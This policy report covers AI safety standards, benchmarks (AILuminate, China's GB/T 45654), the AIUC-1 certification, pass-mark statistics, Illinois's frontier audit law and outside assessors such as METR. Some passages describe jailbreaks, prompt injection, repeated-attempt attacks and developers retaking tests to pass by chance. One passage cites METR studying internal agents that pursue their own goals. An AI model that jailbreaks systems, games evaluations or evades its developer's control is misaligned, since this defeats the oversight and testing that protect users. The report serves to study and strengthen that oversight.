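Some choices in a standard are not really technical. Suppose the hiring software wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified men and 6 per cent of qualified women. A committee writing a standard on bias could allow that gap, forbid it or leave each company to decide. Statisticians can measure the gap, but they are not trained to decide how much unfairness the law should tolerate.

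Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this objection in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), soon after the Commission proposed the AI Act. They argued that private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would do much of the real rule-making, and that the European Parliament would have no binding veto over the result.

The Court of Justice of the EU strengthened the objection in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), when it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, relied on this ruling in a 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman. It argued that if the standards are law, whoever writes them should be as open as lawmakers are required to be.

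The group also considers the drafting of AI standards "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". Of the 143 members of JTC 21 it studied, 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society, according to a summary of its findings, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. A head count is a rough measure of influence, because one stubborn member can have a lot of power in a committee that works by consensus. But companies can pay people to attend meetings for years, which most charities can't afford to do. The group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them.

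Defenders point to the people who do take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Anyone in a member country can also comment during a public enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), but the committee decides what to do with the comments.

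The Commission also answers that it reviews every standard before citing it. The European Ombudsman largely accepted this at the end of the inquiry, finding no maladministration and describing the review as meaningful and substantive. The Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission for more transparency about how EU standards for AI are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

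The review is limited on questions of rights, though. The Commission maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the drafters followed the proper procedure and the text meets the law's essential requirements. The Act doesn't specify an acceptable gap between men and women, so the Commission would have to decide whether a committee's figure meets a requirement that doesn't include one. It could refuse to cite the standard and, if the conditions of Article 41 are met, write common specifications. Legislators could also set the figure themselves and leave only the method of measuring it to the committee. That would answer the objection more directly, but legislators would have to have a political argument they have so far avoided.

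Cost is a simpler problem. In early 2026 Germany's national standards body, DIN (2026), invited the public to comment on the draft of EN 18286 but charged at least €149.80 for a copy. That price might matter to someone rejected by hiring software, even though a large developer would hardly notice it.

Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because harmonised standards are part of EU law.

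People can now use that ruling to request a harmonised AI standard from the Commission. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects such standards, and it did not order the standards bodies to publish them free of charge. The ruling also does not cover ordinary international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

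## Making test results a condition of certification

A hospital that buys a chatbot can learn from a management certificate that the developer assesses its risks, but not how often the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. To find that out, somebody has to ask the chatbot a few thousand questions about drugs and count the dangerous answers.

The case for including test results in a minimum standard is that outsiders can compare and check them. When two developers each set their own risk criteria, an outsider cannot easily compare their risk assessments. But if one model gives 12 dangerous answers to 1,000 questions and another gives 90 to the same questions, anyone can see which did better, and a sceptic can run the test again. The second developer may have an excellent risk register and an active safety committee, but these don't change its model's result, and a hospital should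 still buy the first model.

An automated test is also easier to repeat than an audit. Management auditors return once a year, but the same test can run on every new version of a model before release.

Peter Mattson, president of the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, compared AI models with cars and planes, which also need standard tests. He said in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) that companies are building AI into their products but "have no standardized way of evaluating product safety". MLCommons, the Chinese authorities and an American insurance start-up have each created a scheme based on test results.

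### AILuminate

In December 2024, MLCommons, already known for benchmarks of how fast computers run AI, launched AILuminate, a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. It covers 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, invasion of privacy and theft of intellectual property. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice such as medical advice, are grouped separately because they are harmful in some settings and acceptable in others.

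For each language, MLCommons has 12,000 public prompts for practice and another 12,000 private prompts for the official test. If the official prompts were public, a developer could train a model to refuse exactly those. The tester sends each prompt to the chatbot and records the answer. A group of AI models tuned by MLCommons for this task then checks whether the answer violates MLCommons's written guidelines. The tester can examine a bare model or a complete system with its filters, according to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*.

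The share of violating answers determines the grade. Most of the grades compare the chatbot with a reference system. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the reference is a composite of the two best-scoring open-weight models (models anyone can download) with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column of the table uses an invented figure for the reference system, which is violating answers to 2 per cent of the private prompts, or 240 of them.

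| Grade | Violating answers | Number out of 12,000, if the reference gives 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times, up to 3 times | 361 to 720 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1 per cent of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

Several frontier models have earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But every model tested became less safe when testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. The main benchmark sends one prompt and grades one answer, so it also doesn't cover users who work up to a request over several messages.

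MLCommons is building a separate benchmark for jailbreaks. The benchmark measures how often a system answers safely, then adds publicly known attacks to the prompts and measures again. The drop in the share of safe answers is called the "Resilience Gap", so a fall from 98 to 80 per cent is a gap of 18 percentage points. The draft version concentrates on open-weight models and does not name them, so buyers cannot yet use it to choose between products.

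An AILuminate grade becomes a minimum requirement only when someone with power over the developer, such as a large customer or a regulator, refuses to accept a lower one. MLCommons suggests that companies use jailbreak results as audit records for frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor could then compare the measured jailbreak rate with the developer's own risk criteria.

### China's fixed percentages

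In February 2024 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) as technical document TC260-003. The document became a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is recommended, as "GB/T" indicates, not mandatory. But it supports the filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion, so a company that wants to register such a service has good reason to follow it.

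The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to subvert state power and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and most of the others concern commercial wrongs and the rights of individuals. The company builds banks of test questions about these risks, updates them at least once a month and tests its model on random samples of them.

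| What the company tests | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 marked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent free of all 31 risks, by either method |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

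The best feature of the design is its two opposing limits on refusals. A model that refuses everything passes the first but fails the second. Under AILuminate's grading rules, the same model would earn "Excellent" because it would give no violating answers. The questions that a Chinese model should answer include some on the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot pass by training its model to avoid politics.

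A company also may not take training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of the content in a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that must be acceptable.

The 90 per cent limit is a little stricter than it looks, even though it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. The standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing, so a developer cannot rely on an output filter to pass. The questions also target the 31 risks, and ordinary users rarely ask about some of these, such as subverting the state.

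A more serious weakness is that the limit applies to all the risks together. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on promoting terrorism or extremism. If it contains exactly 50 out of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25. A model that answers all of those badly and everything else well scores about 97.5 per cent and passes comfortably.

The scores are also hard to compare because each company writes its own questions. A developer that scores 93 per cent may have a safer model than one that scores 96, or may just have written harder questions. The numerical limit covers only the 31 risks its drafters chose, which do not include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI, the dangers that most concern people who worry about frontier developers.

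CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the Standardization Administration's text, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures in an industry where companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### AIUC-1 and the accountants

AIUC-1 is closer to a conventional certificate. It covers AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or changing a customer's records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. The requirements cover security, safety, reliability, data privacy, accountability and effects on society, and draw on ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and published catalogues of attacks on AI.

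According to Schellman, which does such audits, certification combines AIUC's technical tests of the agent with an independent assessor's audit of the company. BSI, the British standards body, also offers these audits, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says they cover the company's governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

The technical tests use thousands of hostile scenarios that AIUC derived from real incidents, and testers examine the agent's behaviour at least once a quarter, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Quarterly testing is an improvement on yearly surveillance, though three months is still a long time between tests for an agent with access to a company's payments.

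In August 2026 the accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced an AIUC-1 certificate for aIQ Capture, its platform for gathering knowledge within an organisation. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests for problems such as invented facts, harmful content and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The certificate covers only this platform, so it offers no assurance about the rest of KPMG's AI. The Cloud Security Alliance lists AIUC-1 certificates in the same public register as Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

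The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined in on October 19, 2026, through a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Many software buyers already ask suppliers for the AICPA's SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems. The joint offering gives buyers the accountant's opinion on the company along with test results for the agent. The AICPA is consulting on changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to Umesh (2026) in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*.

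The AICPA and AIUC, which sell this AI assurance certification, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, finds it promising but warns that better methods alone cannot make results credible, because assessors also need expertise and independence. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of work.

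AIUC's business also includes insurance for AI agents. This gives it a reason to test carefully, because an insurer that misses a fault has to pay the claim, while an ordinary certifier may lose some reputation. The test results should also help AIUC set premiums. But the incentive only extends to the policy's limit. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an agent causes $50 million of damage or $50 billion. AIUC also writes the standard and approves the auditors, which is a lot of roles for one company.

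AIUC-1 is meant for businesses that deploy agents. It would not stop a frontier developer from training a dangerous model, though the developer could certify an agent it sells.

### Work on an international test method

ISO and IEC are writing a specification, to be numbered ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, for testing generative AI that takes in text and produces text. Singapore proposed it with a focus on benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. The project began in September 2025, according to DIN. A working group has since prepared a draft of the specification, which ISO titles *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*.

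Its scope includes methods for analysing and documenting results, and it counts safety as part of quality. The published summary does not mention a pass mark, so a regulator or certifier would probably still have to set one.

A pilot in Singapore that paired companies with outside testers suggests that a common benchmark will not be enough for many products. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to test for harmful content in applications open to the public. More often they built test sets for the particular use. The hospital would probably have to do the same for its questions about drugs.

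### Choosing the pass mark

The simplest pass mark is an absolute one, such as China's 90 per cent. Everyone knows the target in advance, and it doesn't change. But a round number has no obvious connection with harm. Ninety per cent may be far too strict for mildly rude answers and far too lenient for instructions on making nerve gas.

Somebody has already met a relative pass mark, such as a minimum grade of "Good" on AILuminate. A developer with billions of dollars cannot easily argue that it is impossible to be as safe as a small model that anyone can download. The drawback is that the mark changes with the reference. Suppose a chatbot gives 240 violating answers, the same as the reference, and earns "Good". If better small models come out and a new reference gives only 60, the same chatbot has four times as many violations as the reference and drops to "Poor". This might be fair, since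 safer technology has become available. But if the new small models were worse, the chatbot's grade could rise without any improvement. Judge Hand's objection to industry custom in *The T.J. Hooper* also applies here, because a whole industry may be too careless, and even its best small models may not be safe enough.

A regulator could instead base the pass mark on how much harm people will tolerate. Suppose it expects 20,000 serious attempts a year to get weapon instructions from a model, and thinks one usable answer in 100 would lead to an attack. If the model always answered, there would be 200 attacks a year. If the regulator will tolerate an average of one attack in 50 years, or 0.02 a year, the maximum failure rate is 0.02 divided by 200, or 1 in 10,000. Under the same assumptions, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, AILuminate's limit for "Excellent", would mean an attack every five years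 on average.

All of these inputs are invented, and a real regulator would have to guess at them too. If only one usable answer in 1,000 led to an attack, the model could fail ten times as often and cause the same harm. But doing the calculation at least requires the regulator to state its guesses, so other people can dispute them. A committee that picks 90 per cent because it sounds reasonable is also accepting some level of harm, but it doesn't know what that level is.

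### How many trials a laboratory needs

A laboratory cannot show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 by running 1,000 trials, even if every answer is safe, because a model that fails twice that often will usually complete 1,000 trials without a failure.

If a model fails at rate *p* and the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A laboratory that sees no failures in *n* trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

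| Trials, all without a failure | Where the number comes from | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Sample for each refusal test in China | 1 in 100 |
| 900 | Roughly the number of tests on KPMG's platform | 1 in 300 |
| 1,000 | Manual sample of answers in China | 1 in 330 |
| 12,000 | Private AILuminate prompts in one language | 1 in 4,000 |
| 30,000 | The regulator's limit in the example above | 1 in 10,000 |

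The regulator's limit requires about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the laboratory needs about 47,000 trials to reach the same conclusion. The trials must also be independent, so 30,000 rewordings of the same 50 questions would not qualify. The bound holds only for requests like those in the test, so a clean result in English would not rule out frequent failures in Welsh.

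The evidence is even weaker when the sample has to cover many hazards. If MLCommons spread its 12,000 prompts evenly over 12 categories, each would have 1,000. A chatbot with no failures on the indiscriminate weapons prompts would have shown only that its failure rate in that category is below 1 in 330, a bound about 30 times the regulator's limit.

Small samples are also a problem for models that fail occasionally. In the invented certificate from the start of the report, a model gave usable weapon instructions three times in 1,000 requests, and the limit was five. The true rate could plausibly be almost 8 in 1,000. The certifier could require the upper end of the plausible range to fall below the limit. With 1,000 requests, a model would then pass only if it failed at most once.

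Developers can also exploit chance by retaking the test. Suppose a certifier asks 1,000 fresh questions each time and requires 90 per cent safe answers. A model whose true rate is 89 per cent will pass about one time in six. If the developer can try four times and submit the best result, it has a slightly better than even chance of passing. A certifier should therefore count every attempt, or at least ask the developer to declare them all.

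### What a low failure rate means for a persistent attacker

A model that refuses a dangerous request 99.9 per cent of the time will still probably answer it at least once in 1,000 independent attempts, which an attacker can make in an afternoon using software. The chance that the model refuses every time is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

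Real attempts are not quite independent. A model that refuses a certain wording once may refuse it every time, so an attacker gains little by repeating it. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than independent attempts would. In both cases, the attack success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the safety of a service that allows many attempts.

A developer can reduce this danger without changing the model. If it suspends users after 20 dangerous requests, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63 per cent to about 2 per cent, unless the attacker opens another account. The Chinese standard similarly requires services to set and announce rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy material. A minimum for frontier developers could combine a limit on the model's failure rate per attempt with a limit on the number of attempts.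 A laboratory can test the failure rate, but an auditor would have to check the limit on attempts because it depends on how the company runs its service.

### When the grader makes mistakes

If a person needs two minutes to judge an answer, 30,000 answers take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, most of it spent reading refusals. Laboratories therefore use AI models as graders, as many companies did in the Singapore pilot. The AI Verify Foundation reports that these graders are versatile and cheap to scale up, but that many participants saw risks in them and wanted controls.

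Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 answers are unsafe, and an automated grader misses 20 per cent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Number of answers | Flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 100 | 80 |
| Truly safe | 9,900 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 179 |

The grader reports a failure rate of 1.79 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent. It classifies 99 per cent of safe answers correctly, but there are so many safe answers that the 1 per cent it gets wrong make up more than half of the answers it flags.

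This grader would mark 1 per cent of a perfectly safe chatbot's answers as unsafe, so the chatbot would fail any limit below 1 per cent, including AILuminate's 0.1 per cent for "Excellent". If a developer halved its chatbot's unsafe answers, the reported rate would fall by only about a fifth, from 1.79 to 1.4 per cent.

Comparing the chatbot with a reference system does not remove the problem, even if the same grader marks both, because false alarms make the two systems look more alike than they are. Suppose the reference gives unsafe answers 1 per cent of the time and the chatbot 4 per cent. Four times the reference rate is "Poor" on AILuminate's scale. But the measured rates would be 1.79 and 4.16 per cent, a ratio of only 2.3, and the chatbot would be rated "Fair".

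A laboratory can correct much of this by having people check some of the grader's work. Reviewing the 179 flagged answers would take about six hours and remove the 99 false alarms. The laboratory would then report 0.8 per cent, which is too low because the grader missed 20 unsafe answers. Those are harder to find because they are among the 9,821 answers that the grader passed. People who read a random 500 of those should expect to find only one.

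A better method is to first measure the grader's error rates on answers that people have already judged, then correct the total. The laboratory subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides the result by the difference between the share of unsafe answers the grader catches and the false-alarm rate. In this example, 0.79 per cent divided by 0.79 gives the true rate of 1 per cent. But the correction works only if the grader's error rates are the same on the new model's answers as on the old ones, and a new model may phrase dangerous answers in ways that the old answers did not include. A standard that sets a limit of 0.1 per cent therefore also needs to limit the grader's errors and require a new human check for each model.

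## Auditing developers against their own safety frameworks

No agreed standard yet limits a frontier developer's riskiest decisions, such as when to stop training a model or how well to guard its weights. But developers have written their own rules in their safety frameworks, and an auditor can check whether developers follow those rules.

A developer's safety framework can be more specific than a general standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no minimum number of hours for expert testing. Suppose a developer promises that before each release, outside experts will spend at least 200 hours trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from the model. An auditor can ask for the experts' time sheets and add up the hours.

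Frameworks can also keep up with the technology, because a company can revise its own document in weeks, while the EU's first harmonised standard for AI took years. The criteria are already public, so nobody has to negotiate them before the audit. A developer would also struggle to argue that a requirement was impossible if it wrote the requirement itself.

Customers and governments already rely on the promises in a company's safety framework when they decide whether to trust the company. For now, they mostly have to take its word that it keeps those promises.

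### The laws that require a framework

The US states of California and New York require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to explain in it how they take recognised standards into account. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both also require these developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. The attorney general enforces the law in each state, according to the law firm Cooley, but neither state requires an independent audit.

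A duty to explain how you use a standard is much weaker than a duty to follow it. A developer could meet the duty to explain by writing that it has studied ISO/IEC 42001 and adopted the parts it finds helpful.

### What Illinois added

Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it in July. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as generally tracking California's and New York's, apart from the audit requirement.

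Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train an equally powerful model without having to be audited under the act.

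The Act covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as foreseeable and material risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A chatbot that encouraged 100 people, one at a time, to harm themselves would not meet the definition.

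The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Latham & Watkins, 2026), but the audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. From then on, the developer must hire an independent auditor every year.

The Act limits the audit to the section that requires the framework, although Skadden describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general. That section also covers transparency reports on new models, quarterly summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally, and false statements about risk. Whistleblower protections and the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours are in other sections, so an auditor could meet the Act's requirements without checking them.

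The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough power to do their jobs. The auditor has to list the people who worked on the audit, explain their methods and the kinds of information they used, and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.

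The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the Act lets the developer redact it on the same grounds, so officials may have to enforce the law without reading the most sensitive findings.

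The attorney general can seek a penalty whether the company skipped the audit or broke its own framework. The maximum is $1 million the first time and $3 million for each violation after that. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### What "generally accepted auditing standards" could mean

The Act requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and report an opinion. Those rules don't explain how to judge the quality of a weapons test. The Act does not define the phrase for AI or appoint anyone to write the missing standards.

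In *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, names the Big Four accounting firms as likely auditors and members of the AI Evaluator Forum as possible ones. An accountant could reasonably use ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, while an AI evaluator might prefer the Forum's AEF-1. Each could argue that its chosen standard was generally accepted.

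The phrase still sets some minimum. Any plausible reading of it would require an auditor to gather and document evidence, so an informal conversation with the head of safety would not count as an audit.

It helps less in deciding what "substantially complied" means. If the time sheets for the promised 200 hours of expert testing show only 160 hours by outside experts and another 60 by the company's own staff, the company has broken its promise, but it is unclear whether the breach is material. Financial auditors call an error material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, and they have decades of cases to guide them. AI auditors have no comparable cases on missing hours of weapons testing. The first auditors in 2028 will have to decide for themselves, and their decisions may well become the "best practices" that later auditors follow.

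### Reviewing compliance with a framework

Developers can have their compliance reviewed before 2028. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that an outside party assess whether a company is following its safety framework. According to the paper, such reviews are likely to increase compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. It also lists drawbacks, including security risks from giving outsiders access, the expense, and damage to the company's reputation. Practices from other industries could reduce these drawbacks but not remove them.

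The paper divides the design of a review into six questions and suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach to each. The answers in this table are examples based on the promise of 200 hours.

| Question | A modest answer | A demanding answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A consultancy | Auditors working with biosecurity specialists |
| What information do they use? | The time sheets | Time sheets, records of the tests and interviews with the experts |
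| How do they assess compliance? | They mark the promise as kept or broken | They also judge how serious any breach was |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The findings, without dangerous details |
| How do the findings affect decisions? | Managers read them | The company delays the release until the experts finish |
| When does the review happen? | Once a year | Before every release |

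The answers to the last two questions depend on each other, because reviewers who come once a year may arrive too late to delay a release.

### Checking the company's claims as well

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a company says about its safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. These standards include the company's own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices.

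A developer can pass a check of its compliance and fail a check of its claims. Suppose its framework requires a report on each model's risks, and the company publishes one on time that describes a serious danger as remote. An auditor who only checks compliance will pass the report, but one who verifies claims will ask for the test results and may find that the danger isn't remote.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that the auditor should examine the whole organisation, because risk comes from how its software, computing hardware and management interact. A model can do harm without going on sale, for example if the company's staff give it too much control over their computers.

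Their proposed audits cover more than most catastrophic-risk laws do. They cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An audit limited to the Illinois Act would leave out many of the social harms.

### What each assurance level lets an auditor conclude

The four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much an auditor had to trust the company. The last column applies each level to the same invented promise.

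| Level | What it supports | Feasible now? | What the auditor might say about the 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on the company's information | Yes. It is the peak of current practice | "The time sheets we received show 200 hours." |
| AAL-2 | Conclusions about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal | "The experts and the internal records confirm the hours, and managers used the results in deciding on release." |
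| AAL-3 | Conclusions about the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | No | "We checked the testing, security and decisions throughout the company ourselves." |
| AAL-4 | Conclusions that rule out materially significant deception | No | "The company could not have faked these records without our noticing." |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. An auditor at any level could write "we found no material deviations", and readers who did not know the level could easily read too much into it. At AAL-1, an auditor could reach that finding even if the company had lied competently.

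A higher assurance level means that an audit's findings are more certain, not that the developer is safer. An AAL-4 audit, which no one can currently do, might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards were very poor.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

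*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

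The signatories have since agreed on deadlines, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each must form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will audit against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for completing their work.

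The accord is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. The accord also leaves the criteria open, with each company setting its own minimum.

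### What outside assessors have seen so far

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might pursue goals of their own. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, which a test of a public chatbot would not allow. The access included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer.

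METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own argument about catastrophic risk from models automating research, which appeared in a risk report the company published in February 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its reviewers saw five passages that the public version left out and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR (2026) expected the company to change the public report to reflect points in the updated review, so the review seems to have been more than a formality.

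Anthropic then extended the arrangement by giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), which announced the change, compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

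METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. An auditor who checked only that Anthropic had published the report would have missed the problem. A few days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations about future models rather than its observations of current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's finding influenced the decision.

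OpenAI made similar agreements in November 2026 with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says each group works within an agreed scope. The table compares the terms with those in Illinois.

| | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can require on-site reading and limit note-taking | The company decides, on grounds listed in the Act, and must describe and justify its redactions | The company publishes a summary and the redacted report within 30 days |
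| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever the agreed scope covers | OpenAI can remove confidential information | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

The Illinois auditor has a legal right to see the necessary materials, while METR and OpenAI's assessors depend on agreements with the companies for access. But METR publishes its own findings, while in Illinois the company publishes the auditor's findings.

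Redaction may matter more than the table suggests. Anthropic redacted the November assessment, removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up their research. That may have been a good reason, but readers, including experts who doubt METR's estimate, cannot check the best evidence for it.

METR's pilot offers a partial remedy. Its report states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The Illinois Act calls for the company to explain its redactions, but not for the auditor to say whether they hide anything important. Adding such a statement to the auditor's report would take almost no effort, and readers would know when to be suspicious of the redactions.

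### A developer that promises little

A second developer could promise "appropriate expert testing" instead of 200 hours, do 20 hours and pass an audit that checks only compliance. The first developer, which did 160 hours of outside testing, could have a deviation listed in its published report and perhaps be fined. Its lawyers would then suggest copying the second developer's wording the next year.

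Illinois law does little to stop developers from writing weak frameworks or weakening them later. A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. But the Act requires the developer only to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and sets no minimum for any of them. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change, but the Act sets no standard for the justification.

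Publishing safety frameworks gives some protection, because customers can compare them and ask why one developer commits to a specific number while another uses only vague wording. Some organisations also publish scorecards that make the comparison easier. Publication helps only if readers have some power over the company and care about the answer.

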